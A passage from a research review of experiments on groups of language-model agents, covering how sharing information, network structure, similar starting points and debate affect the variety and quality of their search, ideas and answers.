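| Fresh chat, no forks | – | 0.55 |
| Forks that keep the chat | – | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks. The exception was codebreaking, where one uninterrupted agent did best.

The four isolated agents had the same total budget, so this result is also evidence about sharing. Twice in every run, the method has four agents all adopt the best solution so far, and it still beat isolation. Like the groups of people who saw each other's routes only every third round, the agents work separately for long periods between copying. Part of the gain may come from how the method divides the budget, since the winning line of work receives about 46 percent of it, compared with 25 percent for each isolated agent. But a single agent that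 received the whole budget did worst, so spending more on one line of work can't be the whole explanation.

An agent that starts with a fresh chat can still stay close to the solution in the files it inherits. In one fork on the packing task, three of the four new agents stayed next to the leader's solution. The fourth moved 43 typical steps in its first submission, and that run finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. An agent that reads a peer's program is in a similar position and may also stay close to that program.

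### Exploring an NK landscape under noise

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tested five language models on an actual NK landscape with K = 1. Each solution was a string of four letters, with 20 options for each letter, so there were 160,000 possible strings, each with 76 neighbours. Only the top 7 percent of strings were workable, and the simulation rejected orders for the rest. Every agent started from the same string, which had a value of 6.87, while the best string had a value of 8.76. Each agent could make 60 measurements, each with a random error of about 7 percent, so it had to choose between trying new strings and re-testing promising ones.

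| | Measurements spent on re-testing | True value of final pick |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 |
| Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 |
| Scripted rule | 23.8% | 7.87 |

The scripted rule re-tested its best string a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tried neighbours of that string. It covered 53 percent of the distance from the starting value to the optimum, and the models covered 40 to 47 percent. The comparison favours the rule slightly, because Karim and Keon chose the number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best.

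The three models that re-tested most had run short of new strings to try. On a landscape built from real protein data, Gemini 2.5 Flash measured an average of only 3.9 different candidates in 60 measurements, and DeepSeek V3.1 measured 2.4. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three and brought Gemini's and DeepSeek's final picks much closer to the rule's. Giving them a summary of their own readings made almost no difference.

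This is a reason to doubt that the simulation results apply directly to language-model agents. A simulated agent never runs out of changes to try, so the only useful information it gets from its peers is their scores. A language-model agent that has run out of ideas may also benefit from seeing which candidates its peers have tried, even on a rugged landscape. However, the agents in this experiment had no tools, and an agent that could write code might generate its own list of candidates.

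An older experiment also found narrow search. Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o a game that people had played before, with ten choices on NK landscapes. On average, the model changed 1.31 choices from its best solution so far, while people changed 2.36. The model's runs also varied less than people's did.

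### How alike are the answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, where a score of 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 for 79 percent of requests. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

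These figures make the answers look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, since pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

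Counting ideas is more informative. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Neither study compared the models with people, who might do the same.

Even answers this similar contain some variety that sharing could eliminate. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river. At that rate, nine independent answers would include at least one other metaphor 77 percent of the time (1 − 0.851⁹ ≈ 0.77). If that metaphor is the best one and sharing eliminates it, the average similarity between answers will hardly change.

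Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. But agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so a team of different strong models may be less varied than it looks.

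Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much pairing models from different families reduces shared errors. Fifteen models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Mixing families lowered the correlation between the paired models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the researchers read the verdicts another way.

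The arithmetic shows why the gain is small. If each model accepts a share p of the false claims and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that share from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If the new partner accepts 25 percent of false claims instead of 20, the share rises to 9.5 percent even with ρ at 0.26.

Mixed teams can also fail together on open-ended work. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 18 models all failed on the same 12.7 percent of a set of science questions when they had to write their own answers, but there were almost no questions they all failed in the multiple-choice version. The models may have failed in different ways, and a lucky guess is easier with multiple choice.

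Runs of the same base model can still take different approaches, however. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each run 20 separate analyses of survey data that 73 human teams had used to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many different analyses as Codex. But 95 percent of the Codex runs used ordinary linear regression and hardly any tried logistic regression, a common alternative, so runs that differ in most choices can still agree on an important one.

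### Agents that repeat themselves

An agent's search can narrow without peers or scores. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models change a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared, so each of those chains produced at most about 20 new structures. Random changes to the same programs produced no comparable narrowing.

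Agents working on realistic tasks repeat themselves too. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search a tree of programs for prediction tasks. Each branch is meant to try something new, but the model often wrote nearly the same program again, so the tree had many branches but little variety. In one run, an agent used a setting that the installed software no longer accepted, then generated nearly identical failing code 72 more times.

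Too little sharing was part of the problem, because the branches had no access to each other's errors. In the AIDE system, 46 percent of the programs hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. When Au and colleagues gave all branches a shared list of known failures and working repairs, that figure fell to 7.8 percent, and the number of runs that would have placed in the top tenth of human competitors rose from 22 to 38 out of 90. This fits Ann and colleagues' suspicion that agents can share reasons for failure more safely than full solutions. The evidence is indirect, because Au and colleagues measured scores and not the variety of working programs. They also used a small model, GPT-5-mini.

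The narrowing often begins early. *SwarmResearch* (2026) notes that long-running coding agents tend to cover only a few broad approaches at first. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents had a pool of 447 datasets to choose from. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same one as their main training data, and none ran a controlled comparison with another dataset.

### What similar starts do to a test of sharing

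As in the simulations, agents that start alike gain less from isolation. Nine isolated agents at 001 on the three-choice landscape had a 97 percent chance of finding the global optimum in one round, but only if their tries were independent. If all nine make the same random change half the time, the chance falls to ½ × 0.33 + ½ × 0.97, or about 65 percent. A sharing team that succeeds in 70 percent of runs would then do better than the isolated agents.

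In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), agents lost 44 percent of their diversity when working alone, and more in groups where they saw each other's opinions. Without the solo runs, a reader would have attributed the groups' entire loss to their interaction.

To separate the causes, researchers can compare sharing with isolation, first in teams that run on one base model and then in mixed teams. If sharing lowers the best result only in the mixed teams, the single-model teams probably had little variety to lose. But mixing models changes a team's ability as well as its variety. For example, Albert and Billinger brought the variation among their simulated players closer to that of people by adding 14 players that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a real problem, weaker members would probably lower the mean result with or without sharing, so researchers also need to measure how well each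 model does alone.

Randomised starts avoid this difficulty because every agent can run on the same model but begin from a different program or direction. The differences may not last if agents drift back to the structures their model tends to produce, so it helps to check how varied the isolated agents still are at the end. Asking for originality may not be enough to keep agents varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more surprising metaphors, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

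The task also has to be hard enough for the agents' results to differ, but not so hard that they all fail. Cai and colleagues gave three small models logic puzzles of increasing size. Scores varied most between runs when a model scored about halfway between random guessing and a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when the puzzles were trivial or far too hard. At either extreme, teams that share information and teams that don't would get much the same scores, whatever effect sharing has on problems of intermediate difficulty.

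## Language-model agents in networked search games

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had groups of language-model agents play Mason and Watts's oil game on the eight networks used in the original study. All 16 agents in a group ran on the same base model, so they might have converged even without sharing information.

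### The game

The map is a grid of 101 by 101 cells, each with a hidden payoff between 0 and 100. As in the human game, agents play 15 rounds, and before each pick an agent sees the payoff of every cell that it and its three neighbours have tried. A group can test at most 240 of the 10,201 cells, or 2.4 percent.

He and colleagues generated 20 landscapes at each of three levels of difficulty. Every landscape has a single highest point, worth exactly 100. The easy landscapes have no other planted peaks, the moderate ones have three and the hard ones have eight, with heights between 70 and 85. Random noise makes every landscape rougher. The share of cells worth 80 or more is about 20 percent on the easy landscapes, 10 percent on the moderate ones and 5 percent on the hard ones. Each type of agent played every landscape on all eight networks, for a total of 480 games per type.

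The language-model agents ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt described the network and the game, and gave each agent the sole goal of maximising its own total payoff.

Two other types of agent used Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical method of search. Each agent estimates every cell's payoff, and the uncertainty of each estimate, from the payoffs that it and its neighbours have found. One version, UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and picks the cell with the highest total. If the bonus is twice the uncertainty, a cell estimated at 50 with an uncertainty of 15 totals 80 and is chosen over a cell estimated at 60 with an uncertainty of 5, which totals 70. The other version, EI, picks the cell with the largest expected improvement on the best payoff so far. Both start at random cells, and an agent that finds the payoff of 100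 stays there.

He and colleagues also included agents that always chose at random, and data from 232 of the games that people had played. The people searched different landscapes from the agents, so the two groups' payoffs can't be compared, but their copying and variety can.

The main measure of success was the mean payoff over all agents and rounds, which rewards early finds, as Mason and Watts's measure did. He and colleagues also recorded the mean payoff in the last round and whether anyone in the group ever found a cell with a payoff of at least 99. They measured variety as the average distance between two agents' cells in the same round, which would be about 52 if everyone chose at random. They counted a choice as copying if it was within a distance of 3 of a cell that a neighbour had picked in the previous round.

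### Sixteen agents in one cell

With the default prompt, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first moves were to the exact centre of the grid. No agent had seen another's work at that point, so sharing can't have caused this. The agents did, however, use the same model and nearly the same prompt.

The centre is a sensible start for a single searcher because no other cell is closer on average to a randomly placed peak. But when all 16 agents start there, 15 of their first 16 measurements are redundant. In the second round, each agent sees that it and its three neighbours tried the same cell and got the same payoff, so only chance and the agents' different numbers in the network can make them diverge. He et al. suggest that the model did not take into account where the other agents would start, though they say it may simply tend to choose midpoints.

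The researchers then added one sentence to the first-round prompt, asking the agent to pick its first cell at random. The mean payoff rose by 9.44 points. By comparison, the effect of path length across all eight networks was less than 3 points for any type of agent. With the random start, payoffs were still 6.53 points higher in the last round, so it did more than speed up the search. The share of games in which someone found a payoff of at least 99 rose from 25–54 percent, depending on difficulty, to 62–76 percent.

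The size of the gain is less surprising given how much a group learns in round 1. On a moderate landscape, a typical cell has a 10 percent chance of scoring 80 or more. If 16 agents pick cells at random, the chance that at least one of them finds such a cell is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent. On a hard landscape, the chance is 5 percent for a single cell and 56 percent for the group.

Both versions used the same model, networks and sharing rules. So similarity among agents can lower a group's results even when their communication doesn't change, and anyone who saw only the default games might have blamed the sharing. The random first cell plays the same role in the grid game as the different starting directions Anthropic gave its nine copies of Claude.

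Copies of a model can open with different moves. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, also placed 16 language-model agents on the eight networks, but in a game with nothing to search for. Two linked agents each named one of ten letters and scored if they matched. Before the game, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked the model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for a letter 2,000 times without any history, and it chose all ten about equally often. This may be partly because the game's prompts listed the letters in a new random order each time, so even a model that always took the third letter on the list would produce the same even spread. Shuffling the options, where they can be listed, might be an easy way to give identical agents different starts.

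### Did short paths help?

The table gives He and colleagues' results for the networks. The slope is the change in mean payoff when the average path length increases by one link, so a negative slope means groups with shorter paths earned more. The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this steep, in either direction, if path length made no difference.

| | Language model, default start | Language model, random start | EI | UCB | People |
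|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.41 | −1.37 | −1.26 | −0.99 | −4.65 |
| p-value, counting games | 0.62 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| p-value, using network averages | 0.26 | 0.003 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.082 |

With a random start, the language-model agents did better on networks with short paths, as people had. The slope of −1.37 corresponds to a difference of about 2.3 points between the fastest and slowest networks. With the default start, path length had no clear effect. Agents that begin in the same cell have little new information to share in the first few rounds, when fast communication would otherwise help most.

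The evidence from people is weaker than 232 games would suggest, because the games were played on only eight networks. Each network has its own path length, so games on the same network are not separate tests of path length's effect. When He and colleagues averaged the games on each network, leaving eight data points, the p-value rose from 0.010 to 0.082. The slope stayed the same size, so the effect may well be real.

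For the agents, averaging had the opposite effect. Every network was tested on the same landscapes, so averaging removed most of the variation caused by some landscapes being easier than others. There were 24 averages, one for each network at each level of difficulty, but they came from only eight networks, which differ in clustering and centralisation as well as path length.

The prediction from NK landscapes is that short paths start to do harm as the number of peaks grows. He and colleagues found no sign of this. The effect of path length did not differ significantly between easy, moderate and hard landscapes for any of the four types of learning agent. Groups on fast networks gained early, and short paths apparently did not lower their payoff in the last round, where all the agents' slopes were smaller than 0.30 and none was statistically significant.

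This is a weak test of the late loss, though, because all eight networks spread information quickly. Even on the slowest, information takes an average of fewer than four rounds to travel between two members, compared with about 34 in Lazer and Friedman's line. Any solution worth copying had time to reach every agent well before round 15. More rounds would not necessarily make the test stronger, because the agents had gathered in one place by then. As He and colleagues note, a longer game would also give later rounds more weight in the mean payoff, making the early advantage of short paths look smaller.

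The network can affect variety among language-model agents for longer when nothing draws them all to the same option. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's letter game, groups on the more centralised or clustered networks, which have longer paths, kept more competing letters in use. A longer memory made agents on these networks settle sooner, but into camps using different letters, while it delayed settling on the other networks. All the letters were equally good, so these results concern only variety.

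### Gathering on the right peak or the wrong one

Language-model agents copied more than people did. By He and colleagues' measure, 77 percent of the agents' choices after round 1 were copies with the default start and 86 percent with a random start, compared with 54 percent for people. Variety fell as a result. In groups with a random start, the average distance between agents dropped from roughly 50 cells to 2 or 3 by the last round, compared with a drop from 43 to 10 in human groups.

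It would be easy to conclude that the agents did badly because they lost their variety. But the agents that used Bayesian optimisation ended just as close together, and 74 to 75 percent of their choices counted as copies. They found a payoff of at least 99 in 91 to 99 percent of games, and by round 5 they had already done so in more games than the language-model agents managed in all 15 rounds. On this task a group that has found the top of the highest peak should all be standing on it. What matters is how well the agents searched before they gathered, and the variety left in the last round can't show that. (Bayesian optimisation suits smooth maps like these, so it might not beat a language model at other tasks.)

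The copying rates may also overstate how often agents deliberately follow one another. An agent using EI or UCB has no rule for copying, but it counts as a copier because its estimates lead it to the same region as its neighbours. An agent that stays where it is also counts if a neighbour was there in the previous round, so once a group has gathered, nearly every choice counts as a copy. A random choice would count less than 1 percent of the time, so chance explains little of the 86 percent, but part of that figure may reflect how early the agents gathered.

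He and colleagues then asked whether agents that copied more also earned more. The correlation was 0.87 to 0.90 for the Bayesian agents and 0.69 for people, but for language-model agents it was only 0.42 with a random start and 0.25 with the default start. They conclude that the language model tended to copy positions largely regardless of their payoffs.

Another explanation fits the prediction from the simulations better. If every agent copies only its best neighbour, some groups will gather on the highest peak and earn nearly 100 per round, while others will gather on a lower peak and earn 75. Both kinds of group copy all the time, so copying is only weakly related to payoff, even though no agent copied carelessly. Deciding between the explanations would require counting how often agents moved to the neighbour with the highest payoff, and how often that payoff beat their own. If agents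 do copy without regard to payoff, results from simulations of best-peer copying may not carry over to them.

The agents also had a selfish reason to stop exploring. Suppose an agent on a hard landscape earns 80 points per round and has ten rounds left. A random cell there yields about 40 points, so trying one means giving up about 40. The chance of landing near the top of the highest peak is below 5 percent, and the agent would gain at most 20 points in each remaining round, so the expected gain is less than 10 points. An agent that cares only about its own total should stay where it is, even though 15 others might benefit from what it found. Mason described this social dilemma in the human game. Asking the agents to maximise the group's best find might therefore change their behaviour, even with the same network and model.

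The experiment has no isolated baseline, which is its largest gap. The agents that chose at random averaged 39 to 47 points, far below the others, which shows that the others learned from payoffs but not that they learned from each other. The experiment therefore can't show whether at least one of sixteen isolated copies of gpt-oss-120b would have found the highest peak more often than a sharing group did.

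He and colleagues used a single model with one prompt and a medium reasoning setting, so other models might not start in the centre or copy as much. The agents' map has at most nine planted peaks and, like the map in the human game, is easier to search than an NK landscape.

### Language models as a swarm

Zomer and De Domenico (2026) did compare sharing with isolation. In *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, they had language-model agents search for the optimum of a mathematical function and compared them with particle swarm optimisation, an older method in which simulated particles move across the landscape. At each step, a particle keeps some of its velocity and is pulled towards the best point it has visited and the best point its neighbours have found.

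The language-model agents made better individual decisions than the particles, but as a group they were prone to premature convergence. Zomer and De Domenico attribute this to the agents' tendency towards consensus and their skill at exploiting patterns. Changing the network could reduce the problem, but the group then usually converged more slowly than the particle swarm.

One possible reason that better individual decisions hurt the group is that they reduce unplanned exploration. A particle's speed often carries it past the best known point, so it keeps testing new places. An agent that spots a pattern can instead go straight to the place the pattern suggests. If all the agents spot the same pattern, they all end up in the same place, and a mistaken pattern misleads them all at once.

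De Domenico, who writes the newsletter *Complexity Thoughts* under the name manlius, adds that groups of these agents could find the global optimum more reliably than isolated agents, only if the pattern of communication preserved enough diversity. This supports the claim that sharing can trap language-model agents on a poor solution. It also suggests that the remedy is to limit sharing rather than abolish it, much as Bernstein and colleagues found with people. The strength of the comparison depends on how many isolated agents there were.

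Slowing communication helped Zomer and De Domenico's agents avoid poor solutions, but He and colleagues' agents finished equally well on every network. The results may differ because He and colleagues tested a narrow range of networks. Every network gave each agent exactly three neighbours, so none came close to a group in which everyone sees everything.

### Little Alchemy 2

An earlier study, *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024), did include fully connected groups. Its agents played a text version of Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Players start with air, earth, fire and water, and the game has 720 items in all. Some items can be made only by combining the results of two separate lines of discovery. Wool, for example, requires both scissors and a sheep.

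Groups of six agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo had 200 steps to make as many items as they could. In the fully connected groups, every agent saw which combinations the other five had tried and whether they had worked. In the other groups, agents worked in three pairs, occasionally visited another pair for 50 steps, and shared information only with the agents they were with at the time. Nisioti and colleagues expected the pairs to explore different paths and combine them later, and the fully connected groups to settle quickly on the same path.

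The groups of pairs made more items only when Nisioti and colleagues forced the agents to copy. In that version, whenever an agent made something new, the program put it directly into the inventories of all its neighbours. When agents had to read about a discovery and decide whether to repeat it, the two kinds of group did not differ.

The agents copied slowly. As the game went on, there were more and more items that an agent could have made from its neighbours' recipes but hadn't. Agents in fully connected groups took longer to copy than those in pairs, perhaps because they had more to copy and longer prompts to read. So the abstract's finding that loosely connected groups outperform fully connected ones depends on a copying rule that the programmers imposed, as in the simulations. Without that rule, the agents shared too little of what they had read for the network to matter.

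GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, and on its own it made about as many items as an agent that combined items at random. Current models follow long prompts far better and would probably copy other agents more readily. That could make them more productive, but also more prone to converging too early, which GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided because it followed its long prompts poorly. The agents in the study by He and colleagues, which ran on a newer model and had only three short histories to read, copied heavily.

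Convergence also does less harm in Little Alchemy 2 than in an NK landscape. A player who copies a recipe gains an item and loses nothing, whereas agent B in the three-choice example had to give up 001 to adopt a neighbour's string. A group whose members have all followed the same line of recipes can still go back and try another, but it loses time. Time is scarce because each agent has only 200 steps, and 50 items already allow 1,225 pairs. Nisioti and colleagues also report that groups did better than single agents when copying was perfect, but six agents with 200 steps each have six times as many steps in total as one agent.

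### The missing experiment on NK landscapes

No published experiment appears to have put groups of language-model agents on NK landscapes and varied K. Such an experiment would test the prediction most directly, because researchers could raise K from 0 while keeping the agents, network and budget the same.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates a scientific community on NK landscapes, where each researcher sometimes copies its best peer. Although the paper is about AI, the simulated researchers follow fixed rules, and no language model makes any decisions.

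Albert and Billinger varied K with a language model, but their agents worked alone. They ran 69 independent copies of GPT-4o at each of K = 0, 5 and 9. Each agent had 24 tries at designing a picture by switching ten symbols on or off, and earned the payoff of every picture it submitted. At K = 9, the agents stopped searching somewhat earlier than people did. Albert and Billinger suggest that a failed try may reduce earnings more at high K, because even neighbouring pictures can have very different payoffs. If so, ruggedness discouraged exploration where there was most to gain from it, even though the agents had no peers to copy.

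These runs resemble the half of the missing experiment in which agents work alone. For the half in which they share information, researchers could add the neighbours' pictures and payoffs to each agent's prompt and change nothing else. They would need more than ten symbols, because 16 agents with 24 tries each could test 384 of the 1,024 possible pictures, and a group that can check over a third of all solutions is unlikely to stay stuck for long. The agents should also start from different pictures and earn points only for the final one. Otherwise, they could converge early because they made the same first move or because exploring lost them points, even if sharing had no effect.

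## Language-model groups that debate or generate ideas

Language models in a group often exchange positions and reasons without scores, as when they discuss a policy, plan a research project or debate the answer to an exam question. These conversations often reduce variety. It is harder to tell whether they also make the results worse, because an opinion or a research idea usually has no agreed score.

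### Opinions with and without discussion

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 25 agents with personas such as a nurse or a retiree discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. All the agents in a run used the same small open-weight model. Their opinions started evenly spread between strongly against (−1) and strongly for (+1). The researchers measured variety as the variance of these positions, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the group is at each extreme.

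Each discussion had a matching solo run that began with the same first-round statements. From round 2 on, agents in the discussion read their neighbours' latest statements as well as their own, while solo agents read only their own. Apart from chance, any difference in final variance between the two runs therefore comes from reading other agents' statements.

On average, variance fell from 0.573 to 0.324 among solo agents and to 0.113 in the discussions. Interaction thus caused an extra loss of 0.212, or 46 percent of the groups' total loss. The discussions ended with less variance than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 cases. Almost all the solo loss happened in round 2. Part of it may be an artefact, because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion.

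In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, although each side began with about 12 agents. In 21 of these, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The groups did not settle on a compromise near neutral, where agents that simply averaged the opinions they read would have ended.

The researchers also tried three prompting strategies. One told agents to rely on their own private view, another balanced the order of the arguments and reintroduced a side that had nearly vanished, and the third made agents reason from their persona's everyday concerns. Without these strategies, the variance had halved by round 2.8 on average. With them, agents' public statements reached that point between rounds 3.6 and 4.0, about one round later.

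Groups in which every agent read all the others lost 86 percent of their variance, compared with 70 percent in a network where each agent had about six neighbours. This fits the prediction about dense communication, but a third network, with nearly as few links as the second, lost 82 percent, so the number of links can't fully explain the differences.

### Research proposals

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that write research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics. The agents, usually three per group, discussed a topic for several rounds, and then one of them wrote a proposal. Chen and colleagues varied the model, the agents' roles, and how they communicated. Each set-up produced 50 proposals per topic, each from a separate discussion.

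Chen and colleagues' main measure of variety, the Vendi Score, estimates how many distinct proposals a set contains, based on the similarity in meaning between every pair. A set of identical proposals scores 1, and a set of 50 with nothing in common scores 50. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4. They also measured the average distance between proposals, the proposals' distance from the set's average, and how rarely the proposals repeated phrases. Five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, and the Vendi Score matched the majority's judgement 87 percent of the time.

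Among single models, those trained more heavily to follow human preferences wrote proposals that were more alike but of about the same quality. Roles also had a large effect on variety. Groups of agents playing first-year doctoral students scored 8.08, and groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to expertise combined with hierarchy or fixed roles. A simpler explanation is that the experts were always an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, whatever the topic, and "clinical" and "biological" were among the most common words in their proposals' titles.

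Quality did not fall along with variety. A language-model judge gave the experts' proposals an average of 8.50 out of 10 and the students' 7.88, though it rated the students' proposals as more workable. The experts' scores were also more spread out, so the highest-scoring proposal probably came from an expert group. These scores are weak evidence because DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and judged the proposals, and the human check covered only variety.

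Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication speeds up premature convergence, but their results on this are mixed. In one format they tested, agents wrote down their ideas blind before talking. In another, agents were split into random subgroups each round. Blind writing gave the most variety at the start, and subgroups kept up more critical exchanges later. Yet the final proposals were more varied when agents had seen the whole conversation from the beginning. With agents playing senior researchers, DeepSeek-V3's proposals scored 3.13 for variety within each topic with full visibility and 2.67 with blind writing. GPT-5.1's scored 2.82 and 2.53. With agents playing students, proposals were about equally varied under full visibility and blind writing.

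This result is less surprising given that the Vendi Score measures differences between the proposals of separate groups, not differences among the members of one group. In Lazer and Friedman's full network, all 100 agents soon hold the same string, but 50 runs with different starting strings could still end on many different peaks. Similarly, a long conversation may lead each group to different ideas, while copies of one model that write without seeing each other's ideas may begin with much the same ones every time. Within a single discussion, the variety of the agents' contributions grew from round to round.

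Going from three agents to seven raised the within-topic score only from 3.09 to 3.32, which Chen and colleagues describe as a steep fall in variety per agent. But each group writes one proposal whatever its size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

### Conversations without a task

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3. They split each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and compared each block's meaning with the start of the same conversation and with the matching blocks of other runs.

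The agents kept using new words but hardly moved to new subjects. In the second half of the 1,000-round conversations, the average distance from the first ten rounds was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is identical meaning. Reddit conversations between people on the same topics moved substantially further from where they began. This comparison matters because distance can level off without any narrowing. A conversation that jumped to a random subject in every block would also stay at a constant distance from its start, but a larger one.

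Kong and colleagues tried 13 remedies, and none reliably widened the conversations. They changed the prompts, the agents' memory, the length of replies and the number of agents, mixed different models, and injected random text. They also used models with weaker safety training and reduced one model's tendency to agree with others. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold, but the conversations' average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more varied made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated a different kind of nonsense.

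A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in much the same way, so exchange between agents may not be the cause. The agents also had nothing to search for, so it is unclear what they missed by staying on one subject.

### When is agreement a loss?

Opinions on abortion and conversations without a goal have no known optimum that a group could miss, so whether agreement does harm depends on what people want from the group. Agreement helps coding agents that need a common data format, and it did no harm in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's letter game. But 25 agents that serve as independent judges become much less useful if they read each other's views first and all end up on the same side.

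Ideas are an intermediate case. A funder who wants ten different projects is worse off if all the proposals are alike, but for a funder who will support only one, variety helps only if it makes the best proposal better. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in their judge's assessments, but a fair test would require carrying out the projects.

### Debates with checkable answers

Debates about questions with known answers show more directly whether agreement lowers quality. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven data sets, covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In a full debate, every agent reads all the others' answers and reasoning and then answers again. In a sparse debate, it reads only some of them. The group's answer is the most common one at the end. The baseline takes the same vote before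 the agents have read each other's answers. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Independent vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |

Independent voting did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Voting also took far less computation, since five agents that debate for five rounds write 30 answers instead of five. Sparse debate had no consistent advantage over full debate.

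For Qwen, however, the loss came from the two mathematical data sets. In arithmetic, independent voting was right 99 percent of the time and five rounds of full debate only 67 percent. On the other five data sets combined, two rounds of full debate beat voting by about one percentage point. When Choi and colleagues tested a larger model on two data sets, debate and voting were nearly equal.

Agreement can lower a group's accuracy even when there is no local optimum to get stuck on. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of five agents is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 68 percent of the time, because it can be right even when one or two agents are wrong. If a debate brings all five to the same answer without making the average agent more accurate, the group is right only 60 percent of the time.

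Choi and colleagues give a model in which debate has this neutral effect on the average agent. An agent's belief works like a tally of answers, and the agent adds a mark for each answer it reads. An agent with six marks for the right answer and four for the wrong one gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. If it then reads five answers that are each right 60 percent of the time, it adds three right marks and two wrong ones on average. Its expected tally is then 9 right marks out of 15, which is still 60 percent. In their experiments, the agents' average accuracy did stay roughly flat from round to round.

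*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured how much independence remains after a debate. After twelve rounds, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered their answers alone for as long. The effect on accuracy depended on the model, and debate helped Llama mainly because reconsidering alone had made its answers worse.

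Limiting communication preserves some of this variety, but a group can fail to use it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested groups of ten agents in which each agent read the answers of two, four or nine peers. None of these groups was more accurate than agents that corrected themselves in isolation. On one set of hard questions, at least one agent had the right answer but the group voted for a wrong one on 22.3% of questions when agents had two peers, and on 13.7% when they had nine. If the answers had come with visible scores, as solutions do on an NK landscape, any agent could have recognised the right ones.

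Stopping early is a simpler remedy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, connected each of eight agents to two peers and compared their answers in rounds 3 and 14. Groups running on GPT-5.6 Luna answered 58.7 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly in round 3 and 54.7 percent in round 14. Most of the other differences were small, and GPT-4.1 did better at school mathematics after the longer debate. But the longer debates used about three to five times as many tokens.

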